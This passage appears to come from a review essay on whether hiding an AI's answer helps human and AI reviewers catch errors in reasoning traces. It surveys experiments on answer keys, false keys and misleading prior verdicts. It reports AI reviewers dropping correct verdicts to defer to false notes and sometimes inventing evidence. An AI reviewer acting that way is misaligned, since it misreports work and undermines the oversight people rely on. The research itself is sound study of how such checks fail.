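Withholding the AI's answer is valuable to a finance officer, who can work out what the firm owes from the invoice and the contract. It is much less useful to a referee with a 70-page proof, because the referee couldn't have produced the proof and has to judge it by reading.

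### Less favourable results

Other trials give less support to having people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient. The AI alone scored 87%, and clinicians without it scored 75%. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes the person rely on it less is likely to reduce accuracy.

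Deciding first doesn't fully protect people from the AI's errors either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays gave a diagnosis before they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the feedback was wrong, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6. It rose by 13.4 points when the feedback was right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased their judgements, and three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce that bias.

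*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a more selective design. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and in one condition the AI's advice appeared only if it contradicted them. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 84% of the time. When it was right, they gave up their own wrong answer 59% of the time. So they were able to tell good contradictions from bad ones, though their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who received advice in the ordinary way. This design also spares people from reconfirming answers the AI agrees with. But when the person and the AI make the same mistake, no advice appears, and the person may take its absence as confirmation.

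None of these papers pools the results of AI-first and human-first designs. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* lists the timing of advice among the questions researchers still have to examine. An average across such different tasks might not be very useful anyway, because the benefit of withholding the AI's answer depends heavily on whether the AI or the person is right more often.

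### Reasoning and evidence with the verdict still on the screen

A better test of conclusion-blind review would show people the AI's reasoning without its verdict. Two recent experiments varied reasoning, highlighting and evidence separately, but neither withheld the verdict.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise here mentions the student's effort and is more specific than "good job". One condition had no AI. The other four showed the AI's label, "correct" or "incorrect", alone or with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding reasoning to a label, but not the effect of reasoning without one.

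People accepted the AI's labels more often when they also saw its written reasoning, whether the labels were right or wrong. With the label alone, they accepted 71% of the AI's wrong labels and overruled 17% of its correct ones. With the reasoning added, they accepted 77% of the wrong labels and overruled 14% of the correct ones. The d′ calculated from these percentages is 0.41 without the reasoning and 0.35 with it, so people got no better at telling when to overrule the AI. The 71% overstates the label's influence, because people with no AI were wrong on 53% of the same kind of items.

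The other experiment is about fact-checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people claims such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents with a click. A third also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of the uncertainty. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

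The type of explanation made no significant difference to whether people accepted the AI's verdict. They accepted 73% of its right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. Across the groups, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10–28% had followed links to outside sources. This fits the view that people check when checking is easy, even with a verdict already on the screen. Explanations partly replaced that reading, since 83% of people in the group without one opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

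In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true, and noticed that they often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To make people pay attention to the AI, the researchers added a time limit and changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Only three people had taken part by then, but the observation suggests that the question a firm asks its reviewers may matter as much as what it hides from them. For example, a finance officer would be more likely to check the contract, rather than just the figure, if asked "What does the firm owe?" instead of "Approve this payment?"

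### One step at a time

Another approach is to reveal the reasoning gradually. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared plain text with three interactive displays of the same solutions to school mathematics problems. The interactive displays showed the steps as text, lines of code or a diagram. Each of 125 undergraduates reviewed ten solutions in a single format, said whether each was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

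| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were flawed. Marking every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any group did. Each person saw only one sound solution, so each format had only about 31 chances to produce a false alarm, and the interactive displays may have made people stricter without anyone noticing. The second column is more convincing, because being suspicious of every solution doesn't help a person find which of its four to seven steps is wrong.

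Even so, the improvement probably didn't come from the order of reading. The interactive displays also gave each quantity its own colour, kept the problem in view beside the solution and added a summary of the key numbers. The text and the diagram appeared one step at a time, but the code did not, and people did about as well with the code as with the text. If showing the steps gradually were the main benefit, people should have done worse with the code. The comparison isn't perfect, because the code had buttons for running through the lines.

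The paper's statistics also need care, because Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test result for accuracy, for naming the step and for time taken, which can hardly be right for all three. The separate comparisons of each interactive format with plain text differ from one another, as they should, and favour the interactive formats in both columns of the table.

None of the experiments in this section had people check a fixed reasoning trace while randomising only whether they could see the AI's answer. Some delayed the answer but also delayed the reasons, while others varied the reasons but left the answer on the screen. The experiments that displayed the reasoning one step at a time changed several other things too. It is therefore still unclear whether hiding the answer itself helps people find errors, which is what a firm would most want to know before adopting conclusion-blind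 review of AI reasoning.

### The answer inside the trace

Such an experiment is harder to run than it sounds, because the AI's reasoning trace may name a candidate answer in its first few lines. Software can easily hide the answer shown above the collapsed trace, but reviewers who open the trace may still see the answer even if its last line is masked.

One of the problems that Zhou and colleagues used asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The right answer is 5 feet × 10 feet, or 50 square feet. Suppose a model writes this trace:

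1. Ten tiles across and twenty along make 200 tiles.
2. Each tile is half a foot wide, so it covers half a square foot, and 200 tiles cover 100 square feet.
3. To check this, ten 6-inch tiles give a width of 5 feet.
4. Twenty tiles give a length of 20 feet.
5. 5 × 20 = 100, which matches.
6. The floor measures 100 square feet.

A tile half a foot wide covers a quarter of a square foot, not half, and twenty 6-inch tiles are 10 feet long, not 20. Each of these two mistakes doubles the area, so the check agrees with the first calculation and makes the wrong answer look sound.

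In this trace, the software can't hide the wrong answer from a reviewer who can multiply without also hiding the errors the reviewer is supposed to find. If it masks line 6, the reviewer still sees 100 in lines 2 and 5. If it masks the figure there too, the reviewer can still multiply 200 tiles by half a square foot each. Removing the 200 doesn't help, because the question gives ten tiles by twenty, so the software has to remove "half a square foot", which is the first mistake. The check multiplies a width of 5 feet by a length of 20 feet. The reviewer can get the width from the question, so the software has to remove the length, which is the second mistake.

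Masking only the printed 100 does less damage, but the reviewer can't tell whether the model multiplied correctly and has to trust that the two results match. If the model had written 5 × 20 = 120, the mask would have hidden the error. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. This is a reason to be wary of removing parts of an argument.

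The lighter mask might still make it harder for reviewers to skip the reasoning, but it does little to stop them from relying on the model's answer, because they know that answer from line 2 onwards.

Revealing the lines one at a time keeps all the text and avoids the masking problem, but only until the first candidate answer appears. A reviewer would judge line 1 without knowing the argument's conclusion. By line 4, the reviewer has seen that the answer is supposed to be 100, and a length of 20 feet gives exactly that. In a long trace where the answer appears early, most of the steps come after it. The software could stop at the first candidate answer and ask the reviewer for a verdict on the steps so far, but it would first have to recognise which of the many numbers in the trace is the candidate.

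An experiment on masking the AI's answer would need three groups reading the same traces. The first would see everything, the second would have the answer masked wherever it appeared, and the third would see the answer but have a similar amount of other text masked. If the second group caught fewer errors than the first, the third would help to show whether the missing text was the cause. With only the first two groups, the harm from the missing text could cancel out a real benefit from hiding the answer, and researchers would wrongly conclude that seeing the answer makes no difference.

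## What happens when AI reviewers are given or denied the answer

An AI reviewer can judge the same solution many times without remembering it, so researchers can change only the answer it is shown and see whether its verdict changes. The experiments on people have not isolated the answer in this way. The results still matter for human review, because AI models increasingly review work first, and a person may see only what they forward.

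Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, ran a large set of such tests. Three AI models each answered 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which step. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but contained an error in the reasoning.

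Eight AI models then reviewed the solutions, sometimes with a trusted answer from outside, like a teacher marking homework with an answer key. The key is separate from the author's own conclusion, which stayed visible in the first four rows of this table:

| What the reviewer had besides the question | Balanced accuracy | Exact first false step named |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solution | 0.637 | 26.1% |
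| The solution and an answer labelled unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| The solution and the same answer labelled correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| The solution and its own first verdict, then the answer labelled correct | 0.783 | 41.8% |
| The solution one step at a time | 0.614 | 19.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound solutions that the reviewer passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

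### Reviewing with an answer key

The rise from 0.637 to 0.796 may not reflect better reviewing, because a program that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the key, without checking the reasoning, would score 0.888. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions with no false alarms, but it would miss the other 24, whose answers were right, and would never identify a faulty step.

The AI reviewers improved in much the same way. With the answer key, they caught about 95% of the solutions with wrong answers, 29.9 percentage points more than without it. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, their hit rate fell by 8.3 points, which could be due to chance, so there is no evidence that the key helped there. Qwen3-32B, which had barely beaten guessing without the key, caught 96% of the wrong answers with it. Fable 5, the strongest reviewer, caught 99%.

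When a solution's final answer was right, giving reviewers the answer key mainly raised their threshold for flagging it. Calculations from the published averages show that reviewers without the key flagged 52.0% of the flawed solutions and 34.5% of the sound ones, while reviewers with it flagged 43.7% and 24.3%. Their ability to tell flawed solutions from sound ones (d′) changed little, from 0.45 to 0.54, while their threshold for flagging (c) rose from 0.17 to 0.43. These averages hide large differences between reviewers, one of which flagged nearly everything, but Trippas and colleagues found a similar shift in people judging syllogisms with believable conclusions.

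Some of this leniency was sensible. Only 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers contained an error, and without the key, only about 22% of the reviewers' flags on those solutions identified a real error. Most of the 24 errors were also harmless. In eight, the model corrected the false claim or made it while exploring an idea. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that didn't affect the result. The other two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to say whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. It correctly said down, but claimed this was because the vibration gets weaker, when the real reason is that the mute adds mass. Two cases are far too few to show how well AI reviewers catch errors of this kind.

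Earlier AI reviewers had a similar weakness. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested small models trained to score each step of a solution. When a solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, most of the publicly available models caught the error less than half the time. Four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions. Developers had mostly tuned such models to pick out solutions with right answers, which helps explain why the models learned to judge the answer.

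The key helped Yeadon and colleagues' reviewers find the faulty step, but it helped them more in detecting that a solution was flawed. With the key, they also pointed more often to a step after the first false one (34.7% of flawed solutions, compared with 20.9% without it), as one would expect if they worked backwards from a wrong answer and stopped too soon. Finding the first false step is hard even for the physicists who set the standard. When they and the AI debate each identified a step, it was the same one only 51% of the time.

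The fourth row of the table resembles commit-then-reveal, except that reviewers see the author's conclusion before they commit and the key afterward. These reviewers named the exact step most often, perhaps partly because they looked at the solution twice. Once they saw the key, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer solutions they had passed. Showing them the key, rather than only asking them to reconsider, raised the rate at which they withdrew flags by 41 percentage points on sound solutions, where withdrawing was correct, and by 19 points on flawed right-answer solutions, where it was a mistake.

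*Do Before You Judge* (2025) had AI reviewers produce their own answer key by answering the question before judging someone else's answer. They became better at spotting wrong answers when their own was right, but marked down correct work when their own was wrong. The trainee teachers who answered before seeing misleading advice probably benefited in the same way.

### Swapping the key

Solutions with wrong answers may differ in other ways from flawed solutions with right answers, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the answer key. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they gave seven of the reviewers a false key that matched the wrong answer. Reviewers flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 38.9 points less often than with no key.

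Reviewers given the false key often passed work even when the mistake had been pinpointed in a review without a key. In 177 cases, a reviewer without a key had named the exact first false step. Reviewers passed 98 of these (55.4%) with the false key, but only two with the true key. Each review started afresh, so reviewers with the false key may have noticed the mistake and dismissed it, or may never have noticed it.

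The researchers then gave the reviewers 50 sound solutions with a false answer key, and flagging rose by 58.0 percentage points. The extra flags are reasonable, because a reviewer who trusts the key has to conclude that something in the solution is wrong. The reviewers also had to say where the error was, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases they blamed a step inside the argument rather than the conclusion. Naming a step is usually better evidence of careful checking than a bare rejection, but here the steps they named were correct.

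Stronger reviewers were no less vulnerable to the false answer key. Without a key, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the flawed solutions and Fable 5 flagged 83.3%. With the false key, they flagged 26.8% and 19.2%, both lower than the weakest reviewers' rates without a key.

An answer key can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues checked 99 questions from the published test they were using and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically unsound. If an AI model makes the same mistake as the official answer, a reviewer using that answer will probably miss it.

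However, AI reviewers don't always follow the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told AI models to mark answers to factual questions strictly by a key, then replaced some of the key's answers with wrong ones. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in marking by the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when a random answer replaced the correct one. The models often rejected answers that matched the key because the key contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5 followed nearly all the keys. The reviewers in the physics experiment may have followed the key more readily because they couldn't confidently solve the problems themselves.

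### Learning another reviewer's verdict

Sometimes a reviewer learns an earlier reviewer's verdict but not the right answer. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI reviewers that can check an agent's work directly, for example by running its code or searching its database. In one case an agent had to move 200 rows of data. The reviewer confirmed that all 200 had arrived, and it passed the work. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had found some requirements unmet. The reviewer again confirmed that all the rows had arrived, but this time it failed the work.

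Across four reviewers and five sets of tasks, such notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. On four of the five sets, a false note saying the work had failed did more damage than one saying it had succeeded.

Brown and colleagues also compared what each reviewer did with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the cases where two Claude models abandoned a correct verdict, the model had investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The other two reviewers more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. Other AI models classified these cases, so the percentages are approximate. These results suggest that at least some of the physics reviewers also noticed the false step and dismissed it.

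A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts helped one of the Claude models resist false notes, which overturned 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%. But true notes also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction is worthwhile only when the reviewer is right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the note.

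### One step at a time

The last row of the first table is evidence against hiding the conclusion. Reviewers who saw one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, scored 0.614, compared with 0.637 for those who saw the whole solution. They also identified the exact false step less often. If the author's conclusion had badly misled the reviewers, hiding it until the end should have helped.

But Yeadon and colleagues point out that this condition changed more than whether the reviewer could see the conclusion. The reviewer also couldn't see any later steps, which might have exposed an earlier mistake. It judged each step separately, and a single objection counted as flagging the whole solution, so false alarms accumulated. A reviewer that wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps will flag about 31% of sound 12-step solutions. Its instructions were also to assume that someone had checked the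 earlier steps, which discouraged it from rechecking them. The reviewer did see the conclusion at the last step, but by then it could no longer object to earlier steps.

Later steps can help a reviewer judge earlier ones. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, trained small models to score the steps of a solution, reading either forwards from the question or backwards from the conclusion. In one example, the solution includes a guess that the *n*th term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 7, 15 is 2*n* − 1, which would give 1, 3, 5, 7. The forward model gave this guess 1.00, because a guess is acceptable if later steps test it. The backward model, which had already read the faulty proof that followed, gave the guess 0.29.

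Neither direction was consistently better. A model that combined the two did better than either alone, and better than pairing two forward or two backward models. These models are much weaker than today's AI reviewers, but the result suggests that reading a solution in both directions may help more than choosing the better direction.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that sees the whole solution but judges whether each step follows from those before it. Comparing it with a reviewer that sees only the earlier steps would show how much hiding the later steps affects the judgments. None of Yeadon and colleagues' conditions hid only the answer, so reviewing a complete argument with its conclusion hidden remains untested here, even for AI reviewers.

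### When the trace claims more checking

The author's account of its own work can also change the verdict. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI reviewers check restaurant recommendations. A customer might want a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed one, and a customer review that exposed the failure was always on the screen. The researchers varied how the AI assistant described its choice, and got these results across the five reviewers:

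| The assistant's account | Wrong recommendations rejected (hits) | Right recommendations rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Each requirement checked in turn | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, with one requirement double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The longer accounts made the reviewers reject more correct work but didn't make them miss errors. The errors were easy to find, so this doesn't show whether reviewers would miss a subtle error in a long trace. Because hit rates were so close to 100%, the small differences in d′ also mean little.

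The customer reviews did not say which restaurant they described, and the AI reviewers gave this as their reason in about 60% of the false alarms. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms, but three of the five AI reviewers still raised more of them with the longer accounts, going from 25% to 65% in the worst case. The rates for the two Claude models barely changed. The AI reviewer with the most false alarms was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one (94.4 and 94.9 out of 100), so a firm couldn't use its confidence to find the mistakes.

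Chen and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the claims of checking rather than to length, because the longest account caused no more false alarms than the second longest. That is plausible, but all the accounts except the longest grew longer as they claimed more checking, and no reviewer saw a long account without such claims.

### What carries over to people

People have tended to react to traces in the opposite way. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace rejected fewer correct answers than people who saw only the answer. The tasks were different and the groups were small, but a trace that makes a company's AI reviewer stricter may not do the same to its staff.

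AI reviewers may sometimes be reasonable stand-ins for people. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used AI models to rate whether explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and a small study with human raters supported this use. But in Park and colleagues' experiment, the number of missing steps the AI reviewers found depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and their results varied even when the prompt was the same. A researcher could therefore make AI reviewers look better or worse than people by changing the prompt.

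The scoring problem does apply to human reviewers. A person with an answer key could also score 0.888 on the physics solutions without reading any of the reasoning. If a firm tests its reviewers on flawed work whose final answers are wrong, and shows them the correct answers, it will learn very little about whether they can check an argument.

The size of the effect in the swap test probably doesn't carry over to human reviewers. The instructions told the AI reviewers that the false key was correct, and they had nobody to ask about it. A finance officer who sees a note confirming a doubtful payment can call the person who wrote it. But the AI reviewers received the whole solution every time, while an officer who sees the word "confirmed" may never open the reasoning. It is easier to believe that the direction of the effect carries over, since the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' trial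 also abandoned correct diagnoses after seeing someone else's wrong one.

A firm could run the swap test on its own staff. It would give reviewers solutions it knows to be wrong, tell half the reviewers that another department had confirmed the answer, and count how many in each group named the faulty step. The firm would have to deceive its reviewers for a while, and once they found out, they might trust genuine confirmations less.
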